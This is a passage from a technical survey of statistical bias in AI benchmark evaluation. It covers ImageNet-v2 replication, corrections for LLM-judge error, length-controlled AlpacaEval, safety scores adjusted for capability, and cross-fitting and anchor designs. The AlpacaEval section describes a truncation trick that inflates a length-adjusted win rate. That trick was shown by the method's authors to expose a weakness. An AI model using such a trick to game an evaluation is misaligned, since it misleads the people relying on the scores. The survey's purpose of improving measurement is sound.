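Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. They illustrated this with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and matches the rigged coins with fair coins that landed heads all ten times. The two groups have identical records, but in the next ten flips each of the chosen fair coins will land heads about five times.

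The judgement of ten workers is also a noisy measure of how recognisable a photograph is. Candidate photographs from Flickr were less recognisable on average than images that had passed ImageNet's original selection. When eight of ten workers choose a Flickr photograph, chance has more often raised the count than lowered it, so the photograph is probably less recognisable than an ImageNet image with the same eight votes.

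Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simple case in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With *n* workers per image, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates, whose shape is described by α and β. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% unfiltered. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share is still 9%.

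They then asked 40 new workers to judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the ImageNet-v2 images. The new set had previously been two points higher and was now more than four points lower. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the team had screened the workers more strictly and paid them more, so the two experiments differed in more than the number of workers.

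To rule out this difference, the team also analysed Recht and colleagues' own data. When they matched images using five workers instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts. When they used some workers for matching and the others as a check, the matching workers' figures were 2 to 3 points too high. This check is the strongest evidence for the mechanism because it used the original workers and procedure.

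Estimating how much of the drop this explains is harder. Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet-v2 images to match the selection frequencies of the originals and recalculated each classifier's accuracy.

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting with the 40 new judgements | 5.7 points |
| The same, corrected with a jackknife | 4.6 points |
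| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

Simple reweighting still leaves some bias, because 40 judgements are also noisy. The *jackknife* repeats the calculation with one worker left out at a time, then uses the changes to estimate the result for an unlimited number of workers. The last method fits curves to the unseen true frequencies and treats the workers' choices as noisy draws from them. By this estimate, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop, or about 70%.

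The exact figure depends on the fitted curves, although Engstrom and colleagues report that it changed little when they varied the curves' flexibility. They name two other sources of bias that could explain part of the remaining 3.6 points. First, workers differ in how readily they select any photograph, and the model leaves out the noise this adds. Second, the original images had passed two selections, years apart, by people who may have understood the categories differently, while the new images had passed only the later one.

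Recht and colleagues had already proposed that the new images were harder, and Engstrom and colleagues supplied a reason, so the two teams disagree less than one would expect from their numbers. After the correction, each point gained on the old images corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, so there is no longer clear evidence that better classifiers lose less. There is also no sign that their advantage shrinks on the new images, as it would with overfitting. The dispute therefore matters most to anyone using the drop to measure how fragile classifiers are, and much less to anyone choosing between two of them.

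*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) cites ImageNet-v2 as an example of a benchmark update with more challenging images than the original.

### Second runs, independent bins and unfiltered items

The simplest remedy is to run the reference model again on the selected items and use only the new run as the baseline. This removes the false gain of 37.5 points in the thousand-item example. For results by difficulty, an evaluator with ten runs of the old model can use five runs to sort the items and the other five to measure the baseline. Sorting by the results of other models also works, as long as neither of the compared models is among them.

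One extra run may not be enough when evaluators count individual successes. Xu, Yan and colleagues evaluated the untrained model at the start of every training experiment, which gave them 11 independent sets of 128 attempts per problem. They pooled these into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested whether each trained model's success rate was significantly higher. As a control, they held out each of the 11 sets in turn and treated it as a trained model. They found no false gains, but 11 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-gain rate of up to 24%.

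On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, models trained on a stronger model's answers improved on 8 to 11, while models trained on their own answers improved on at most two. For the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, this difference could be due to chance. With four sets of baseline runs instead of 11, the estimated false-gain rate of the two-success rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the team used. The team needed nine sets to get within two percentage points of the estimate from all 11.

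None of these extra runs corrects B's unfair lead over A, because the selected items still over-represent A's real weaknesses. To correct it, builders need a random sample of the items the filter rejected. In the example, A scores 37.5% on the 400 selected items and should score 75% on a sample of the other 600. Weighting the two results by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 60%. B scores 60% on both groups, so its weighted score is also 60% and its lead disappears. Sampling 100 rejected items adds a standard error of about 2.6 points to A's total. TruthfulQA has a partial substitute for such a sample, since its builders wrote some questions without testing them on GPT-3.

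If the rejected items no longer exist, evaluators may still be able to reconstruct the original score from difficulty levels. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues write a model's score as

score = Σₕ p(h) × R(h),

where p(h) is the share of items at difficulty level *h* and R(h) is the model's accuracy at that level. A benchmark with more hard items changes p(h). If the builders drew items at random within each level, R(h) stays the same, and anyone who knows the original shares can put them back. A's second run on the 400 selected items gives 90% on the 50 easier ones and 30% on the 350 harder ones. Giving each group half the weight restores the score of 60%.

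This method needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the answers used to select the items. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend using the average error of a varied group of models built with techniques that predate the harder benchmark. They also warn that the original score can't be recovered if the builders chose hard items in some special way within each difficulty level. Filtering against one model does this when other models set the difficulty levels, because at every level the filter tends to keep the items on which that one model is unusually weak.

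## Corrections for judge error, answer length and general capability

Evaluators also adjust scores for known distortions. An AI judge may mark wrong answers as correct or score long answers too highly, and a safety benchmark may partly measure general capability. Each adjustment requires an estimate of the distortion's size, and that estimate often comes from the same answers or models being compared.

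### Correcting a judge's pass rate

When answers are too open-ended for an answer key, evaluators often have a language model mark them. Two numbers describe such a judge's errors. Its *sensitivity* s is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity* c is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a system's true pass rate is t, the judge will on average report

r = t × s + (1 − t)(1 − c).

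Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

t = (r + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 answers right. The judge passes 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so the raw rate is 66%. The correction formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 60%. With this judge, the raw rate is too high for systems below 75% and too low for systems above it. The gap between two systems also shrinks to 0.6 times its true size, so a ten-point lead appears as six points.

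To estimate s and c, evaluators compare the judge's marks with human marks on a labelled sample. These estimates tend to be too high if the evaluators also used the sample to improve the judge. Suppose they try ten judge prompts on 100 right and 100 wrong answers and keep the prompt with the highest J. If the prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's measured J will be about 0.08 too high. Its apparent sensitivity will be about 0.93 and its apparent specificity 0.76, so the formula corrects too little.

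| True pass rate | Raw rate | Corrected, true error rates | Corrected, judge tuned on the labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 66% | 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 84% | 90% | 88% |

The leaky correction is still much better than none. A true ten-point lead is estimated as 8.8 points, and the ranking doesn't change if the judge makes the same kinds of error on both systems. The bias would be smaller if the prompts' errors were correlated. Tuning the judge's pass mark on the labelled answers has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for the limited number of labels, but not for a search over prompts.

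Including the labelled answers among the evaluated ones does no harm in itself. If people have marked every evaluated answer, the correction formula returns exactly the human pass rate, however the evaluators tuned the judge. The bias appears when they apply the tuned judge's error rates on labelled answers to unlabelled ones, where it makes more mistakes. However, the usual error bars assume that the labelled and evaluated samples are separate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) makes explicit.

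### Corrections that rest on a few labels

Tuning is often a smaller problem than having too few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. If it marked 5% of a large set as similar, correcting for these error rates would give 2.2%. With one more false positive among the 94, the corrected rate would be 0.9%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty. However, the labelled set contained no pairs of two human reviewers, so the study had to assume the same error rates for those pairs.

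*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether products recommended by language models exist in a shop's or site's catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study therefore kept the raw rates as its main result.

Its judge beat five alternatives on the worst net error in any catalogue, but the researchers had used that same measure to choose it. The gap, 0.075 against 0.282 for the next best, is probably too wide to be explained by luck among six candidates. A subtler leak came from the labelling form, which showed people the judge's verdict before they gave their own. This draws the human labels towards the judge's verdicts and makes the judge look more accurate. New labels collected with the same form would not reveal the problem, because they would have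 the same bias.

The error rates also have to be measured in the same units as the raw rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns in customer-service-style agents. The raw rate counted individual turns of conversation, not failure patterns, so the paper offers its estimate that true failures are three to six times as common as the raw rate only as an illustration. It concludes more firmly that when a judge misses this much, a reported failure rate of zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

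### One set of error rates for two systems

Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when correct answers are more common in the evaluated set than in the labelled one, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If that holds, evaluators can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system.

The judge's error rates may differ between systems, because a judge can be more lenient towards one system's style. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and the judge has the error rates above, so A's raw rate is 66%. System B is right 65% of the time, but the judge passes only 80% of its right answers and fails 80% of its wrong ones, so B's raw rate is 59%. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 60% for A and 48% for B. B should lead by 5 points, but it trails by 7 before the correction and by 12 after it, because the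 formula divides the whole gap between the raw rates by J, including the part caused by the judge's bias.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The comparison corrected with shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the J values were closer (0.40 and 0.52), and the corrections worked better.

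Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing error rates, and warns that similar values are necessary but not sufficient. In the invented example, J is 0.6 for both systems and the ranking still reverses. Measuring J also requires human labels for every system, which removes much of the saving from sharing error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make them more precise. It resembles the remedy that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt applied to shortened benchmarks. People mark a random sample of one system's answers, and the judge marks all of them. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

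human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose human graders pass 58% of 200 sampled answers, and the judge passes 65% of the same 200 but 66% of the whole set. The sample seems to contain slightly too few right answers, so the estimate should rise by a fraction λ of the one-point difference. With λ = 0.64, it becomes 58.6%. Any λ fixed in advance gives the right result on average, because the difference between the judge's two pass rates averages zero over random samples. Evaluators choose λ to minimise the noise in the estimate, so it is near zero for a useless judge.

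The gain in precision can be large. The standard errors below are for a system with a true pass rate of 60%, the judge from the first example, 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited unlabelled answers.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points |

With this judge, the human pass rate alone would be a better estimate than the Rogan–Gladen formula gives. The formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the system's pass rate directly. However, it works on a labelled sample with a deliberately chosen mix of right and wrong answers, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a representative sample. In Fiedler's simulations, the performance of PPI++ also declined less than the formula's as judges got worse.

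Tuning the judge on the labelled answers undermines this method too. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists among its assumptions that the predictor is independent of the labelled sample. In the extreme case, the judge has memorised all 200 human marks, so the judge and human pass rates on the sample are both 58% and the best λ appears to be 1. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is the judge's raw pass rate on all answers.

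*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) lets evaluators use the same labels for tuning and for correction by means of cross-fitting. Applied to a judge, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled answers at random into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, tune a judge on the other four.
3. Have that judge mark the part it has not seen, as well as all the unlabelled answers.
4. Average the five judges' pass rates on the unlabelled answers.
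5. Add the average difference between human and judge marks on the labelled answers, always using the judge that had not seen the answer.

*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that every difference in the last step comes from an answer that was not used to fit the judge that marked it. A simpler option is to tune on half the labels and correct with the other half, but then neither step uses all of them. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024), which builds its intervals by resampling, also found cross-fitting more powerful than a single split.

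*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns against preprocessing or tuning on the whole labelled set before dividing it. People often break this rule with an AI judge by reading all the labelled answers, say 200, before writing its instructions. Splitting the answers afterwards doesn't restore independence.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A judge can also make systematic errors, which evaluators would rather model than count. AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a system's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's, and reports how often the system wins. The judge favours long answers. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking it for detail raised the rate to 64.3%.

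Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = q + v × L + k × d.

Here *q* is the system's overall quality relative to the baseline, and *v* is the effect of length on its results. *L* is the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation and compressed to between −1 and 1. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty *d*, and *k* measures how strongly the system responds to it. After fitting, the method sets *L* to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities over the instructions. If *q* = −0.4, *v* = 0.8 and *L* = 0.5 for every instruction, and difficulty is ignored, the raw win rate is 50% and the adjusted one is 40%.

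| Part of the model | Fitted on | When a new system arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty *d* of each instruction | All systems together, once | Frozen |
| *q*, *v* and *k* | Each system's own results | Fitted for the new system only |

Because the difficulties are frozen, adding a system leaves all earlier scores unchanged. The difficulties were set using more than 120 systems, so each system had little influence on them. The other three numbers are estimated from the same 805 comparisons as the reported score, but a closer fit doesn't in itself raise the score, so the usual upward bias from fitting and scoring on the same data matters little.

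The length effect *v* is the weak point, because each system's own answers determine its correction. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting a system's answers to a few characters, except for good answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to the answers being short and predicts that the system would do well if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For one GPT-4 system, this raised the adjusted win rate to 25.9%, although the raw rate was 3.7%. A penalty on large values of *v* reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

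A similar problem can arise without cheating. If a system's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, L is close to 1 on every instruction and the data can't separate *q* from *v*. The equal-length result is then an extrapolation that depends heavily on the penalty.

The correction changed the leaderboard substantially. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| System | Average length | Raw win rate | Adjusted | Change in rank |
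|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral-based system | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | Down 12 |

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems. The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also used the same correlation to compare their method with alternatives, including several ways of dividing by length, so selection may have slightly inflated the 0.98. The best alternative reached 0.96.

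The adjustment removes only part of the sensitivity to length. Asking Mixtral 8x7B for concise or detailed answers moved its raw win rate between 13.7% and 24.6%, but its adjusted rate stayed between 23.0% and 23.7%. For the June 2023 GPT-4, the adjusted rate still moved from 21.6% to 33.8%, a range almost as wide as that of its raw rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a Llama-based model's adjusted rate from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length. Some of these changes may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something the user needs.

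Chatbot Arena's style control, introduced in 2024, adds differences in length and formatting to the regression that turns votes into ratings. It estimates one set of style effects for all systems instead of a separate length effect for each. A single system therefore has little influence on its own correction, so the truncation trick should gain much less. However, a shared effect can be wrong for a system whose longer answers really are more useful. The ratings can also shift whenever the operators refit the regression with new votes, whereas AlpacaEval's old scores stay fixed.

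### Safety scores adjusted for capability

Some safety benchmarks give higher scores to any model that reasons better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They converted 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks to a common scale, then combined them into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that varies most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

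| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's views | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

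Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present a larger model as an advance in safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, found the same pattern item by item. It fitted an item response theory model with several abilities to 100 models' answers to over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 interprets the two main abilities that emerged as safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and almost not at all with safety, while WMDP correlated at −0.89 with reasoning.

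Some of this correlation is built in, because BBQ's own questions helped to define the abilities. Ren and colleagues avoided this overlap by leaving safety benchmarks out of their capability score. They found a correlation of 0.77 for BBQ questions whose text contains the answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones, where a model should not guess. BBQ seems to track reasoning in part, and how strongly may depend on the mix of questions. Ai2 also reports that the most informative 10% of questions give nearly the same picture of the models, but it chose and tested those questions on the benchmarks used for the fit. Its test on held-out answers is better evidence, with the method predicting 79% of results correctly, against 70% for a simpler rule based on each model's average.

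Ren and colleagues recommend reporting these correlations and designing benchmarks that don't depend on capability. An evaluator could also adjust the safety scores by fitting a straight line to the models' capability and safety scores and reporting each model's distance from it. This distance, the *residual* e, is meant to show how much safer a model is than others of similar capability. But the fit includes the model being judged, so that model's own scores affect the line it is compared with.

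### Leverage

How far a model pulls the line depends on its *leverage*. With M models, where xᵢ is the capability of model *i* and x̄ the average,

hᵢ = 1/M + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)².

If a model's safety score rises by one point, the line at its position rises by hᵢ points. The effect on the residual follows in three steps:

1. Fit the line to the other models, and let u be the new model's distance above it.
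2. If the new model lay exactly on that line, adding it to the fit would change nothing.
3. Moving it up by u raises the line at its position by h × u, so the residual is e = (1 − h)u.

The true distance from the other models' line is therefore e/(1 − h), the *leave-one-out residual*. Evaluators can calculate it without refitting anything.

Suppose nine models have capabilities of 1 to 9, and a new frontier model has 15. Its leverage is 1/10 + 81/150, or 0.64. If it scores 10 points above the line through the other nine, its ordinary residual is only 3.6 points, and dividing that by 1 − 0.64 recovers the 10. The model with a capability of 6 has a leverage of 0.1. If it scored 5 points above the line through the other nine, its ordinary residual would be 4.5 points, and it would rank above the frontier model.

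The most capable models tend to have high leverage, so the ordinary residual understates the differences that people most want to know about. The effect is milder in a larger pool of models. The capability scores that Ren and colleagues publish give a leverage of about 0.14 for Mixtral 8x22B, the strongest model they list, and about 0.30 for a very small Qwen model.

Leaving the model out of the fit corrects the average size of the difference but doesn't make it more certain. In the ten-model example, if models typically scatter by 5 points around the line, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 8.3 points. The ordinary residual of 3.6 points has a standard error of 3.0, so both are 1.2 standard errors from zero. A significance test that accounts for leverage gives the same result for the ordinary residual as for the leave-one-out difference.

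Leaving out one model isn't enough if its close relatives remain. Suppose the developer releases two versions of the frontier model, both with a capability of 15 and 10 points above the older models' line. When an evaluator leaves out one version, the other still pulls the line up, and the leave-one-out residual is only 3.6. Evaluators should leave out the whole family and recompute the capability score without it. The formula assumes that this score is fixed, but Ren and colleagues derive its scaling and weights from the same pool of models.

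Even a well-estimated residual measures only how safe a model is compared with what its capability predicts. On WMDP, a very capable model can lie above the line, meaning it is safer than expected, and still have more dangerous knowledge than a weak model below it.

### When removing a confound adds information

Subtracting the effect of a nuisance variable can create leakage if someone then trains a model on what remains. One example is the covariate correction for brain scans that Rosenblatt and colleagues tested. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) recommends estimating such a correction on the training data and applying it unchanged to the test data, so that it does not link the two.

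Even with that precaution, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that the correction could put the confound into the data instead of removing it. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.30 in one group of people and 0.31 in another. Subtracting the group averages leaves −0.30 and 0.70 in the first group, and −0.31 and 0.69 in the second. The groups now have the same average, but each value reveals which group a person belongs to. A linear model can hardly use this, whereas a decision tree can split between −0.31 and −0.30. The normalised zeros in the microbiome data revealed the cancer types in a similar way.

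Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated the danger with an extreme case, using the outcome itself as the confound to be removed. On data about bank customers, a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after this correction. When they shuffled the features to destroy any real information, the AUC was 0.48 without the correction, close to guessing, and 0.99 with it. Real confounds are weaker, but when they simulated confounds only partly correlated with the outcome, performance still rose after removal in five of ten data sets.

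*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* may contain a real example of leakage. Its models predicted test scores slightly better after the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education. The researchers attribute this to leakage, although removing noise can also improve predictions.

A corrected pass rate or safety residual doesn't carry this risk as long as evaluators only average or compare it. The risk arises if they adjust transcript features, for example for length, and then train a monitor on the adjusted features. Shuffling the features before the adjustment is a useful check, since a monitor that still beats chance must be using information that the adjustment added. But a monitor that does no better than chance in this test may still rely on leaked information when the features aren't shuffled. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the leak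 depended on how the feature and the confound were distributed together, and ordinary shuffling destroyed that pattern and hid the leak.

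## Designs that keep fitting and scoring apart

An evaluator can prevent most of these biases by never scoring an answer with parameters that were fitted using that answer. The simplest way is to fit on some items and report on others. This reduces precision, and the more elaborate designs are mostly meant to recover it or to handle items and systems that are related to each other.

### A single split of the items

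1. Before looking at any results, divide the items at random into a tuning part and a reporting part.
2. Fit everything on the tuning part, including prompts, thresholds, maps and weights.
3. Freeze the results and score each system once on the reporting part.

If the tuning and reporting items are independent, chance gains on the tuning items can't inflate the reported score, however flexible the fit. But the split leaves fewer items for reporting, and using a share *f* of the items for tuning multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − f). Using half the items multiplies it by 1.41, so a standard error of 3.5 points on 200 items becomes 5.0 on the remaining 100. Using a fifth multiplies it by only 1.12. A fifth may be enough to fit one temperature, but not to find a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate.

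Halving a benchmark can change the order of models with similar scores. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) took pairs of models within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark and rescored them on random halves matched to the whole for subject and difficulty. On a typical half, the share of pairs that swapped places ranged from 11% on HellaSwag to 35% on WinoGrande, the smallest of the five benchmarks.

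An evaluator who draws several splits and reports the most favourable one reintroduces the selection effect. Publishing the random seed before running the systems prevents this.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets every item count towards the reported result. The evaluator divides the items into, say, five folds and scores each fold with a fit made on the other four. The standard error is then close to that of the full benchmark. Each fit uses only four fifths of the data, so the result is slightly pessimistic. The evaluator can fit once more on all the items to get the version people will use, but should report the cross-fitted score with it. Cross-fitting a threshold produces five slightly different thresholds. The evaluator should use each one to decide the alarms in the fold left out of its fit, then add up the decisions across folds.

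Making each fold a single item can badly distort the score, even though it leaves the most data for fitting. Suppose a model gets ten of 20 answers right, and someone predicts each answer's chance of being right from the share of right answers among the other 19. A right answer gets 9/19, or 47%, and a wrong one gets 10/19, or 53%. The AUC is 0, although the predictions contain no information about the individual answers. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) finds that adding a second loop of cross-validation doesn't solve this problem. Giving every fold the same share of right answers solves it in this example.

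Error bars can also be too narrow, because the five fits share most of their data. Roth checked the usual 95% interval, which divides the spread between folds by √K, and found that it contained the true value only 55% of the time. Leaving out the division raised this to about 87%. Roth tested classifiers that were retrained for each fold. The problem should be milder for a single threshold, which changes much less from fold to fold.

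### Nested cross-validation

Sometimes an evaluator has to choose a method as well as fit it, for example by deciding between temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Reporting the best cross-fitted score of the three would again be picking the best of several. Nested cross-validation puts the choice inside a second loop:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. Compare the three maps by cross-fitting within the remaining folds.
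3. Fit the winner to all the remaining folds and score the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every fold.

The selected map may differ between folds, so the result describes the whole procedure of choosing and fitting a map rather than any single map. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites work by Varma and Simon in which nested cross-validation considerably reduced the bias of ordinary cross-validation.

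Nested cross-validation adds little computation in benchmark scoring, because a language model's answer to an item doesn't depend on the fold. Ten prompts on 200 items need 2,000 answers with or without nesting, and refitting a threshold takes a moment. The usual objection, that nesting takes too much computation, is more serious when each fit trains a model. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 100 configurations require 2,500 fits in the inner loop, by the formula in *RobustModelMaker* (2026). *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) offers a method that needs less computation because it resamples stored predictions.

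Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, accept that flat cross-validation, the simpler alternative to nested cross-validation, gives scores that are too high. But they argue that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pick the best classifier, as long as all the candidates' scores are too high by similar amounts. This seems right for a developer's private choice, but a published score would still be too high, and the ranking could be wrong if one system gains more from tuning than another.

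### Splitting the models as well as the items

A difficulty scale partly reflects chance in which models were tested and which items they answered. What a held-out test can show therefore depends on whether the evaluator holds out models, items or both.

| Held out | What the test shows about the scale |
|---|---|
| Single answers | Whether it can fill in gaps for known models on known items |
| Whole items | Whether it can predict the difficulty of an item nobody has answered |
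| Whole models | Whether it can score a newcomer |

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) hid a random 10% of the answers of nine reference models. In three of four categories, scales with more numbers per item fitted the visible answers better, even by a criterion that penalises extra numbers, but predicted the hidden ones worse. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) held out whole items from the Duolingo English Test's practice version because it aimed to predict an item's difficulty from its features. For comparing AI systems, holding out models matters most. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) tested tinyBenchmarks this way, using only the training models to choose the 100 items and fit the scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did the same for their short safety tests.

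Zheng and Yang combined the two kinds of split. They wanted to know whether close rankings depend on items that favour one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, over equally able models from another. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Divide the models into two halves, keeping all the models from one owner together.
2. In one half, choose the number of abilities in the scale by hiding some owners and some items and predicting their results.
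3. Still in that half, find the items that favour particular families least, and keep half of all the items.
4. Freeze the selection and its weights, and use them to rank models from the other half.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

On four of the five benchmarks, this selection reversed 31 to 47% of the near ties between families, compared with 11 to 25% for the random halves. On WinoGrande it reversed 34%, but the random halves reversed 35%, so that figure isn't evidence that the selection had an effect. Splitting by owner kept each model's own answers from influencing the choice of items used to rank it.

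Many owners publish modified versions of the same base models, so related models still ended up in both halves. The main pattern remained when Zheng and Yang used model names to identify and exclude those that were likely related. The design also needs a large pool of models. They had at least 1,823 per benchmark, whereas an evaluator with 20 frontier models would be fitting the scale on ten. With so few, leaving out one developer at a time is probably better.

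### Frozen scales and anchor items

An evaluator can also fit the scale once, publish the item numbers, and change nothing when a new system arrives. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) scores new models this way. So do Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta. GIM gives partial credit and converts each score to log-odds *y*, adjusted for the judge's leniency. With the discriminations *a* and difficulties *b* fixed, the new system's ability is

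θ = Σ aⱼ(yⱼ + aⱼbⱼ)/Σ aⱼ².

The formula contains no other system's answers, so old scores stay put and the newcomer can't bend the scale on which it is measured.

Item parameters have to be fixed before the new model's answers come in. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* holds the item parameters fixed while it estimates the abilities of newer models, but it had already fitted those parameters to every model's answers, including those of the newer models. The effect may be small in a large pool of models, but a forecaster working at the earlier date could not have had the resulting scale.

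Frozen scales age as models solve the items or train on them. To replace a version without losing the comparison with old scores, evaluators carry some items over as *anchors*:

1. Fit the new version separately.
2. Find the straight line that best converts the anchors' new difficulties into their old ones.
3. Use that line to convert the new systems' abilities.

Suppose the anchors have a mean difficulty of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale, and −0.3 and 0.8 on the new one. One simple method sets the slope to 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and the constant to 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.875. A system with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale then has an ability of about 2.1 on the old one.

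Any error in this line affects all the new systems together. If chance shifts each anchor's relative difficulty by about 0.3, the average of 20 anchors is off by about 0.07, and testing more systems doesn't reduce that. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) repeats the conversion for many plausible sets of item parameters, so that the final error bars include this error. Anchors must also stay secret. If new models have trained on them, the anchors look easy in the new fit, and the conversion makes every new model look better than it is.

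*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) chose 40 prompts as anchors, partly by how little their difficulty differed between English and other languages. This selection doesn't obviously favour any language, but some of the prompts will have looked stable by luck, so treating them all as perfectly stable makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

Models can also serve as anchors. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item, which is rarely feasible with human test-takers, so the same models link all the parts of a benchmark. The link is weaker when few systems have taken both versions of a benchmark. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, revised its task set in January 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the old and new values of seven systems on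 a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If the slope were 1, multiplying by a constant would convert one version's values into the other's. The paper recommends choosing the linking systems or items in advance, from across the range of scores and from several model families.

Hugging Face's leaderboard changed versions without any such link. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests that the BIG-Bench tasks common to both versions could still provide one.

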